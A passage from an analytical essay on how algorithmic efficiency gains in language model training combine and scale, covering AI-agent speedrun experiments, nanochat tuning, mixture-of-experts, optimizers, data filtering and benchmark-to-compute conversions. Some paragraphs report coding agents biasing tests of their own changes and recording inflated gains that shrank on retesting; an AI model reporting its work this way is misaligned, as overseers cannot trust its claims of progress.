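The best evidence that the gains persist when the improvements are combined comes from larger models. Contributors to a second track, which uses a 350-million-parameter model, transferred most of the main track's improvements in essentially one step, so their joint gain could be measured directly, without multiplying individual gains. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds similar total gains on both tracks and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the gains are slightly larger in the smaller models. For most of the improvements, it remains unknown how much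 each contributes and whether it would help in a different system. Muon is an exception, since the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have adopted it.

### Pruning a stack of changes

A variant of the speedrun allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked on this variant for two weeks. They carried out about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

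The agents were good at stacking methods but rarely tried to remove any, so Prime Intellect tested the main stacks by removing one component at a time. In the most thorough round, removing harmful components from Claude's final stack saved about 20 more steps. That is only 0.7 percent of the run, but a third of the 60 steps by which the final result beat the human record.

An agent has little reason to keep a component that makes things worse when it first tries it, so most likely some of these helped earlier and became harmful once other changes were in place. Noise could also explain it, since a component can enter the stack after a lucky run. The pruning round also included a new search over some of the settings, so removing components may not account for all of the 20 steps.

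The two agents' final stacks weakly suggest that some modifications can substitute for others. Both stacks used Contra-Muon, a modification of Muon, and applied another optimizer, SOAP, to part of the network. Codex also used two further modifications, Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, which Claude had switched off. Yet Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950. Perhaps the rest of Claude's stack already provided the same benefits. The stacks differed in many other settings, though, so this is far from a controlled comparison.

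Prime Intellect also noticed that agents sometimes biased their tests of added changes. They did not always retune the learning rate when trying a new optimizer, and they abandoned some methods that might have worked with a better learning rate.

Noise can make gains appear to combine badly even when they don't interact. In its later study, METR ran AI agents on the main speedrun from record 78, with up to $10,000 per agent run. According to the scores recorded along the way, Claude Opus 4.8's most important changes should have saved about 1.9 to 2.1 percent in total, and GPT-5.5's about 1.6 to 1.7 percent. When METR retested each solution with more than 40 runs, it measured savings of about 1.5 and 1 percent, respectively. For two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent progress disappeared entirely.

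METR attributes this shortfall to statistical noise. Interactions between the changes can't cause it, because the agents measured the gains in sequence. Training times and losses vary from run to run, and an agent that keeps whatever scores best tends to keep lucky results. The same problem affects any forecast that multiplies many small published gains, because researchers are more likely to publish the lucky ones.

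### Automated tuning of nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat, a successor to nanoGPT, has a leaderboard for the time needed to match the original GPT-2 on 22 evaluations. In March 2026, he let an AI agent modify a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that training became 11 percent faster when Karpathy applied all of them to a larger model.

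gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's announcement, describes the improvements as additive and compares them to twenty discount coupons that all work together. The published numbers can't establish independence, however, because this was another sequential test, in which the agent tried each change on top of those it had already kept. To check for interactions, someone would have to add each of the 20 to the original model separately.

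The result also cannot show whether the gains add or multiply, because with gains this small the two totals are nearly the same. The time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speedup of 1.12x, or about 0.6 percent for each of the 20 changes. Twenty gains of 0.6 percent total 12 percent if they add and 12.7 percent if they multiply.

There is better evidence that the changes transferred to a larger model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes, they carried over easily from 12 layers to 24. Karpathy launched the new 24-layer run with the same command as the previous record, except that he trained on 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. The validation loss was very slightly lower. If the changes left the arithmetic per token the same, the bundle has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09x, and the rest of the time saving comes from processing each token faster.

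This would have been hard to see from benchmark scores alone. Karpathy trained the previous record model seven times with identical settings, and its scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. With the automated changes, the average rose from 0.257 to 0.269 over five runs. That rise is smaller than the gap between the best and worst of the earlier runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large between averages.

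Some settings that work in a 12-layer model work less well in a larger one. The original batch size of about half a million tokens was tuned for 12 layers, and Karpathy found that a 26-layer model does better with a million. Doubling the batch size and slightly shortening the run cut the training time by about 5 percent. The nanochat notes give only the joint effect of the agent's 20 changes, so a few of them may have been useless or mildly harmful in the larger model even if the group as a whole transferred.

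Karpathy later had the agent look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time fell further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Two of the changes that helped came from speedrun contributors. One mixes a little of the previous token into each token, and the other lets the model subtract the output of earlier layers before it makes its prediction. Both had helped in a system with many other unusual features, and they still gave some gain in a different one. The size of that gain relative to the original is unknown.

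The missing test of independence for nanochat would need one version of the 12-layer model for each of the 20 changes, which is few compared with the 700 trials the agent has already run. But a gain of 0.6 percent is easily lost in noise, so each version would need many repeated runs to show whether the 20 gains multiply to the measured total.

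## Advances whose gain depends on the amount of compute

Most experiments that combine several changes use models far smaller than frontier models. An advance with a 1.4x gain in such a model may have a gain of 1.1x or 5x in a model trained with a million times as much compute, in which case its gain is scale-dependent.

Scale dependence and dependence on other advances are separate properties. An advance can have either, both or neither:

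| | Same gain whichever other advances are in place | Gain depends on other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Same gain at every scale** | An advance that makes each parameter count as two | Adam instead of SGD |
| **Gain changes with scale** | An advance that makes the scaling law steeper | Muon instead of AdamW |

The parameter advance and the steeper scaling law are idealised examples, because nobody can test a real advance with every combination of others. In the Chinchilla formula, the parameter advance gives 2x at any amount of compute, with or without a data advance. If another advance multiplies effective compute by ten under both the old scaling law and the steeper one, it cuts the compute needed for any given loss tenfold under both. That advance and the steeper law are therefore independent, even though the gain from the steeper law grows with compute.

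Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same scaling exponent for transformers trained with SGD and with Adam, so Adam's gain barely changes with scale in the range they tested. But most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Sengupta's experiments suggest that Muon's gain depends on the architecture, and in several studies it also shrinks as models grow.

### The gain as a function of compute

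When a gain changes with scale, a single number can't describe it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define a CEG function, f. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with

C / f(C)

Suppose both methods follow scaling laws with the same loss floor. The old one has constants A₁ and α₁, and the new one has A₂ and α₂. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

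f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

The gain is constant only if the exponents are equal. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain grows as a power of compute, and if it has the smaller one, its gain shrinks. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods' lines are parallel only if the exponents are equal.

Estimates based on published benchmark results often assume that an algorithmic advance gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, describes capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute and assumes that better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope. It acknowledges that they may also change the slope. Testing this would require comparing algorithms at fixed compute, for budgets of very different sizes, which the paper leaves to future work.

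To combine two scale-dependent advances, A and B, start with the old method and compute C. With A in place, developers need only C/f_A(C) to match it. Now let f_B|A be the gain from adding B to models that already have A. Its input is the budget of a model with A, which is C/f_A(C) and no longer C. Dividing that budget by B's gain gives the compute needed with both advances, so the total gain is

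f_AB(C) = f_A(C) × f_B|A(C / f_A(C))

Suppose A gives a 10x gain at every scale, and B, when added to models with A, gives a gain of (C/10^16)^0.25, where C is compute in FLOPs. With A, developers need only 10^19 FLOPs to match the old method at 10^20. At 10^19 FLOPs, B gives 1,000^0.25, or 5.6x, so the total gain is 56x. Evaluating both gains at 10^20 FLOPs would give 10x each and overstate the total as 100x.

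The figure of 100x combines gains at two different losses. B gives 10x to developers who already have A and still spend 10^20 FLOPs, but their loss is lower than the old method's with that budget. The error is not evidence about whether A and B are independent. If they are, B alone gives 5.6x to developers who use the old method with 10^20 FLOPs, and the gains of A and B at the old method's loss multiply to 56x.

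The correct total therefore depends on which baseline researchers used to measure B. If they had measured a gain of (C/10^16)^0.25 by adding B to the old method, and the advances were independent, the correct total would be 100x.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured a large scale-dependent gain by fitting scaling laws to LSTMs and transformers of many widths, with the loss floor set at 1.9:

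| Model | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

A tenfold increase in compute reduces the LSTM's remaining loss by 14 percent and the transformer's by 19 percent, so the compute gap between them widens from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4.

Even the 29x figure probably relies on some extrapolation. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4. But the largest LSTM in the experiment had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes only about 10^17 FLOPs.

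At larger scales, the gain depends heavily on which model's budget we hold fixed. These are the results of setting one budget to 10^22 FLOPs and solving the fitted equations for the other:

| Fixed budget | LSTM's compute | Transformer's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | about 340x |
| Transformer | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10^22 | about 3,250x |

Both are values of the same CEG function, one at an LSTM budget of 10^22 FLOPs and the other at a budget more than 3,000 times larger. "The transformer's gain at 10^22 FLOPs" could mean either, though they differ by almost a factor of ten. Rounding in the published constants adds a smaller error, giving gaps of 6.8x and 25x at the two measured losses instead of 7.9x and 29x.

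The main uncertainty is whether the curves stay straight. Reaching 340x means extending the LSTM curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM, and reaching 3,250x means extending it more than eight. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the experiment for a similar extrapolation, and pointed out that scale dependence might change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain from all the advances they studied depends on the scaling exponents. They changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed because they had measured the loss at that scale. The estimate, originally 3,360x at 2023 levels of compute, then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x, but this also changed the predicted losses for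 runs they had carried out.

A 25 percent error in the gap would be much larger than the statistical error of the fit, which is about 0.001 for the LSTM exponent, but poor settings could still cause it. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found little literature on how to scale LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might have a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech that also found a steeper curve for transformers, but other work found that architecture hardly affects the exponent.

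Small differences between exponents can matter too. The Retro transformer, which has older components, has an exponent of 0.089, and the modern transformer has one of 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues consider these close enough to treat the gain from modernising as constant, which is reasonable within their experiments. But if the difference is real and persists, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.8 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOPs.

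### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

A gain can change with scale even if it doesn't follow a power law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching by assuming that the Chinchilla formula gives the true loss and that developers had previously followed Kaplan's rule:

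N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

For each budget, they worked out the loss under Kaplan's rule and then the compute that reaches this loss with the best split. Their formula gives these gains:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOPs) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6x |
| 10^18 | 1.1x |
| 10^19 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
| 10^22 | 3.4x |
| 10^24 | 18x |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOPs. Kaplan's rule makes the model too small in smaller runs and too big in larger ones. At 10^24 FLOPs, it gives 1.2 trillion parameters and about 140 billion tokens, while the best split is 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Testing the switch only at 10^19 FLOPs would therefore have shown almost no gain.

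These gains are measured against a rule, and it is unclear how many developers followed it. The budget also matters when combining advances. A Retro transformer with Kaplan's split needs only about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs to match an LSTM trained with 10^22, and at that smaller budget the formula gives a 1.1x gain from switching to Chinchilla's split. Multiplying the transformer's gain by 3.4x, the gain from switching at 10^22 FLOPs, would make the total three times too large.

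### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues sort advances into two classes without fitting a function to each. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute. It is compute-dependent if it gives little or even does harm at low compute but helps much more at high compute. They estimated the gains mostly from the papers that introduced the advances:

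| Class | Advance | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-dependent | Transformer | 20–50x |
| | Mixture-of-experts | 7–11x |
| | Sparse attention | 4.8–7x |
| | Multi-query attention | 1x |
| Compute-independent | Rotary encoding | 1.7x |
| | Layer normalization | 1.67x |
| | FlashAttention | 1x |

Most of these estimates come from a comparison at one scale, so they can't show how the gain changes with scale. The classes also partly reflect where an advance is most useful, not only its training gain. Multi-query attention is in the compute-dependent class largely because it saves memory when people run large models on long texts. In its original test, it cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds but left training time almost unchanged.

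Sanderson and colleagues also trained nanoGPT models with two of the compute-dependent advances:

| Advance | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.673x | 0.931x |
| Sparse attention | 0.515x | 0.964x |

Both advances made training less efficient in the smaller model and had a gain close to 1x in the larger one. This fits a compute-dependent advance, but an advance whose gain levels off at 1x would produce the same results.

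The published losses and gains also contradict each other. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention with 3.535, both below the baseline's 3.542. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, any method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters, which would strengthen the case that its gain depends on compute.

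The gains from the supposedly compute-independent advances also changed with scale. Layer normalization and rotary encoding each lost roughly half their log gain between the smaller model and the larger one. Every advance tested had a gain closer to 1x in the larger model, whether its gain in the smaller model was above or below 1x. A common cause, such as the fixed run length of 50,000 steps, could explain this better than a division into compute-dependent and compute-independent advances.

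Sanderson and colleagues noticed that all the compute-dependent advances they identified affect attention, though they warn that this might be a coincidence. Mixture-of-experts doesn't really fit the pattern, because it usually doesn't change attention.

### The dispute over mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2x over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. They chose this figure after reviewing earlier comparisons, without testing mixture-of-experts themselves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues instead that the gain is probably larger than 2x and grows strongly with compute.

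Early evidence suggested the opposite. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts and 200 billion parameters. Adding experts always lowered the loss, but by less in larger models. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that this fixed amount of text was responsible. They fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to each kind of model:

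| Model | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.115 | 0.147 |

Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from extra text than dense models do, and slightly less from extra size. Dense models therefore catch up if developers enlarge both kinds of model without adding text, but fall further behind if developers add text as well. Krajewski and colleagues also allowed the size of each expert to vary, since many small experts often work better than a few large ones. They estimated a gain of 20x at 10^20 FLOPs and more than 40x beyond 10^25. Their models had at most 3.7 billion parameters, so the figure for 10^25 is a long extrapolation.

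Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and also found a gain that grows with compute, but a smaller one. They predicted a gain of just over 7x at 10^22 FLOPs for a model that activates 3.1 percent of its experts for each token. With their fitted constants, this gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for a gain well above 2x, though a comparison at one scale can't confirm how fast the gain grows.

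Some of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as the advance. Gundlach and colleagues studied progress up to 2023, and they acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may have scale-dependent gains. But Tian and colleagues found that the gain grew with compute even when the expert configuration stayed the same. A constant 2x therefore looks too low for current models. It is unclear by how much, since the estimates for 10^22 FLOPs range from 7x to well over 20x.

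### Gains that shrink with scale

Other advances help less in larger runs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning the settings of each. The fastest alternatives, such as Muon, use the matrix structure of the weights. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4x in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. The papers that introduced the alternatives had often claimed 2x, but adjusting the learning rate alone in a common AdamW recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

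Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps shrinking the weights) according to rules based on the model's width, the gain stayed near 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the right rules, it quickly disappeared. They point out that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute. Slightly mistuning a large model can therefore obscure the entire gain.

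*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers who had found the decline, points to part of the cause. It introduced Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of controlling it indirectly through weight decay. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay needed about 10 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gave a speedup of 20 to 30 percent that grew with the length of training. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's.

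How Muon's gain changes with scale thus depends on another advance. A forecaster who extrapolated the decline under ordinary weight decay would predict almost no gain at the frontier, but developers who use Hyperball or better tuning rules might keep most of Muon's gain.

It is clearer why data filtering loses value as compute grows. A filter raises the average quality of the training text but leaves less of it, so developers with a lot of compute have to repeat what remains. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed this for models trained on images and captions. In the shortest runs, keeping the best 10 to 20 percent of the data worked better than keeping 40 percent, but the advantage faded quickly as training went on and the data repeated.

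Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered with unfiltered text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but it gave the best results at high compute if the model had at least 330 million parameters. With their smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, there was no sign that the unfiltered text would ever overtake most of the filtered sets.

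At that point the gain from filtering falls below 1. With still more compute, the gain can't be measured, because a model trained on the filtered text can't match the loss of one trained on the unfiltered text, no matter how long the training lasts. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training without a filter might become the best choice from about 10^30 FLOPs, which is far beyond any training run so far. The change depends on compute relative to the available text, so it would come much earlier for developers with a small specialised collection.

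The mix of growing and shrinking gains may partly reflect what developers have needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they kept scaling up compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Past exponents would then poorly predict which kinds of advances come next.

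### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithms every year but increasing amounts of compute. The transformers' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over dense transformers stays at 2x.

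In this example, the gain over LSTMs rises without any new discovery, because each new transformer is larger and a larger transformer has a bigger advantage over the LSTM that would match it. For a transformer trained with compute C, the rounded exponents make this advantage grow as C^0.39. If compute grows by 4.1x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the gain grows by 73 percent a year. This is somewhat above the published 63 percent, but it shows that the growth comes from the increase in compute.

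A developer in 2026 gets no benefit from transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs, because the alternative is last year's transformer. The growth rate of that advantage correctly describes how much more compute someone still using LSTMs would need, but extrapolating it doesn't predict how much less compute it will take to match a current transformer.

The 0 percent in the example assumes that the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant, which is disputed. If the gain instead doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOPs, as Krajewski and colleagues estimate, it grows by about 9 percent a year with the same growth in compute. With Tian and colleagues' constants, it grows by about 15 percent a year. Unchanged algorithms would then appear to improve every year, even when compared with dense transformers.

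## Benchmark scores and compute multipliers: data and model improvements combined

Most experiments that combine advances change the model and keep the training text fixed. Data improvements are harder to include because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. A model's loss depends partly on how closely the test text resembles its training text. Researchers use benchmark scores instead and convert the point gains into equivalent compute. Two advances can look independent when measured in benchmark points even if their compute-equivalent gains don't multiply.

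### Seven recipes and seven data sets

An experiment from September 2026 combined seven model recipes with seven data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which has a newer optimizer, position encoding, normalization and activation function. The data sets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more heavily filtered.

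The experimenters trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs, and looked for the best split between model size and text each time. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOPs, these were the gains:

| Improvement from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
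| Data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Product of the two | 1.9x | 44x |
| Measured together | 1.57x | 15x |

The experimenters compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data to calculate a joint yearly rate, which compounds to 15x. Multiplying the separate gains from the recipe and the data overstates this joint gain by a factor of three. On a log scale, the joint gain is 71 percent of the sum of the separate gains.

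Random error doesn't easily explain this gap. The published range for the joint rate, 1.49x to 1.65x a year, compounds to between 11x and 20x, but even the low ends of the recipe and data ranges multiply to 26x.

Yet the experimenters concluded that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They based this on the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each data set explains 88 percent of the variance in those scores.

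### From points to compute

Additive scores do imply multiplicative gains under one condition. Suppose the score S depends on compute C as

S = s × log₁₀ C + a + b

where a depends only on the recipe, b only on the data, and the slope s is the same for every combination. A recipe that raises a by Δa reaches the old score with less compute, and its gain is 10^(Δa/s). Data that raise b by Δb have a gain of 10^(Δb/s). With both in place, the gain is

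10^((Δa + Δb)/s) = 10^(Δa/s) × 10^(Δb/s)

so the gains multiply exactly. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, for example, two 5-point improvements are worth 3.2x each and 10x together.

Now suppose the slopes differ. At some budget, the improvements are additive, with each adding 5 points alone and both adding 10 together. But models with both improvements gain 15 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while all the others gain 10. Models with both can then match the baseline score with only 10^(10/15), or 4.6x, less compute. If their slope were 8 points instead, they would need 18x less. The scores at the original budget are the same in both cases.

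The experiment shows some sign of unequal slopes. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an early open language model, scored higher than GPT-2's at every budget up to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs but lower at 10^19, so the two curves cross, which straight, parallel curves can't do. The experimenters suspect that noise in the benchmark caused the crossing, since NeoX had the lower loss on held-out text.

If scores don't rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding the points from two advances can give the wrong combined gain, even when every method's curve has the same shape. Suppose the old method scores 30 at some budget, 40 with ten times the compute and 60 with a hundred times. Two advances that each raise the score from 30 to 40 are worth 10x each. If their points add, the pair scores 50, which the old method would reach with about 32x the compute. If the advances are independent, their gains multiply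 to 100x and the pair scores 60. A researcher who expected points to add would then mistake the extra 10 points for synergy.

Multiple-choice benchmarks tend to have this kind of bend at the bottom, because guessing sets a floor and scores rise slowly just above it. Small models often score near that floor, so if the score gains from data and model improvements add, their combined compute gain would be smaller than the product of the separate gains, as in the experiment. Near a perfect score, the curve flattens and the combined gain would be larger than the product.

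### How much 88 percent can hide

The additive formula's fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. Assume that scores at the four corners of the grid rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that the gains over the 2019 baseline are the published 3.7x, 12.0x and 15x. The new recipe then adds 5.7 points, the new data adds 10.8, and the two together add 11.8 instead of the 16.5 that an additive formula would need. Even so, the best additive formula explains 94 percent of the variance in these four scores. Most of that variance comes from the old recipe with the old data scoring far below the rest, which any sensible formula captures.

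The share of variance also depends on which recipes and data sets the experimenters included. The Pile, a 2020 data set that includes medical papers, patents and parliamentary records, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because such text does little to improve OLMES scores. Including a data set that lowers every recipe's score adds variance that the additive formula easily explains. This makes the fit look better but does not show how the best recipe works with the best data.

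The grid also cannot show what makes up the other 12 percent, because the experimenters trained each of the 49 combinations only once, which mixes interactions with random variation between runs. If the 12 percent is all noise, the scores may be additive, but if much of it is interaction, that interaction could be small everywhere or large in a few combinations. For instance, training with their GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile, which might reflect a real dependence between recipe and data or just a flaw in the implementation.

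The additive formula has 13 free constants for 49 scores, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Adjusting for this lowers the share of variance explained from 88 percent to 84 percent. Repeated runs of the four corner combinations would be a much better test, and would take less compute than repeating the full factorial design.

### Which partner stayed fixed

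To measure a recipe's gain, the experimenters had to train the old and new recipes on some data set, and to measure the gain from data they had to choose a recipe. The gap between 44x and 15x means different things depending on these choices:

- If they used the 2019 partner both times, these are adding tests and the improvements are substitutes, with an interaction factor of 0.34. The new recipe would be worth 3.7x on the old data but only 1.25x on the new.
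- If they used the 2025 partner both times, these are removal tests and the improvements are complements. Their gains with 2019 partners would multiply to only about 5x, well below the joint 15x.
- If they used an old partner for one and a new partner for the other, the gains form a sequence and should multiply to 15x whatever the interaction. The gap would then have to come from noise or from measuring at different scores.

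Their description of the method doesn't settle this. They define each gain against a reference recipe or data set, but don't specify which data set they used to compare recipes or which recipe they used to compare data sets. They mention comparing the losses of the NeoX and GPT-2 recipes on FineWeb-Edu, a recent filtered data set, so they may have compared recipes on modern text. The recipe gain would then be closer to what a removal test measures, and it would be premature to call recipes and data substitutes.

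The threefold gap is about as large as the step from one tested budget to the next, so the result depends on how well the curves fit between budgets. The experimenters had to extrapolate for NeoX and the Pile, which makes those gains less reliable but doesn't affect the comparison between 2019 and 2025. Tuning also complicates the results, because OLMo-2 came with published learning rates for small models, while the other recipes shared a rule that the experimenters fitted themselves. They expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to exceed their error bars.

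The joint 15x is the better total for forecasters to use for these six years because it doesn't depend on the multiplication rule. But it applies only to small models and to OLMES. The data that helps most on a coding benchmark, for example, would probably be different.

### Minerva and the slope of the old curve

The conversion from benchmark points to compute can matter far more than any interaction between the improvements. Davidson and colleagues' largest estimated gains were for Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning removes. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits the most common answer.

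Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute and read the gains off that line. Dividing the joint gain by the gain from fine-tuning shows how much voting adds:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Voting on top of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700x | 1,200,000x | 700x |
| OCWCourses | 67x | 2,400x | 36x |
| GSM8k | 5x | 6x | 1.2x |
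| MMLU-STEM | 5x | 12x | 2.4x |

On MATH, voting adds almost as many points as fine-tuning does. The total is so large because PaLM's scores there rose slowly with compute.

Davidson and colleagues' summary table lists the combined gain on the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and OCWCourses, as more than 2,000x. That figure matches the smaller of the two fitted values, rounded down, so it depends on the same straight line even though it is presented as a lower bound. The direct evidence is that Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion on both benchmarks. PaLM took 67 times as much compute to pretrain, so fine-tuning alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67x.

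Beyond the compute of the largest PaLM, PaLM's line is an extrapolation. The 1,200,000x gain for the 8-billion-parameter model depends on extending the line to about 18,000 times that compute. If the line became twice as steep beyond the largest PaLM, the gain would be about 9,000x, even though every measured score would be the same.

The conversion can even make an improvement look like a loss. Davidson and colleagues used a different family of models to make a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, they got a gain of 0.05x, even though the technique had raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. Without the technique, that model scored lower than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted line sloped downward and a higher score corresponded to less compute. Davidson and colleagues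 call this estimate meaningless.

### InstructGPT and the range of available models

The total gain of more than 3,900x for InstructGPT is the product of 30x for human demonstrations and 130x for reinforcement learning, and it requires no fitted line. The 130x is roughly the ratio between the largest and smallest models compared, which have 175 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so no direct comparison within that range can show a bigger gain. Multiplying it by 30 assumes that demonstrations would still give the largest model a 30x gain. Trained on them, that model would have to beat a version of GPT-3 with more than 5 trillion parameters and only a good prompt, and no such version exists. The two gains are in sequence, but the second was measured at a higher level of performance than the first.

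The measured gain also depends on the benchmark here. Both figures are based on human preference, which the reinforcement learning was designed to improve, so they favor the method. On three other benchmarks, one for truthfulness and two for summaries, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, a gain of more than 130x. On many others there was little or no gain. A forecaster could therefore list InstructGPT as a 1x, 130x or 3,900x advance.

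### Reinforcement learning and the base model

Reinforcement learning has since become one of the main sources of progress, which raises the question of whether gains from post-training depend on the pretrained model underneath, usually called the base model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10x over ordinary models such as GPT-4o on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That estimate does not establish whether the same training would give a 10x gain on a weaker or stronger base model.

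Reinforcement learning would probably be worth much less on a very weak base model. It strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the method began to work for language models partly because better data had made base models good enough to earn some reward. OpenAI likewise says it turned to reasoning models after GPT-4 proved able to use step-by-step reasoning productively.

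Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In one experiment, they varied how often the pretraining text included the simplest problems in a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model. The models failed to transfer their skills to the setting when it made up 0.1 percent of the text or less, but 1 percent was enough for them to solve even problems that needed 20 operations.

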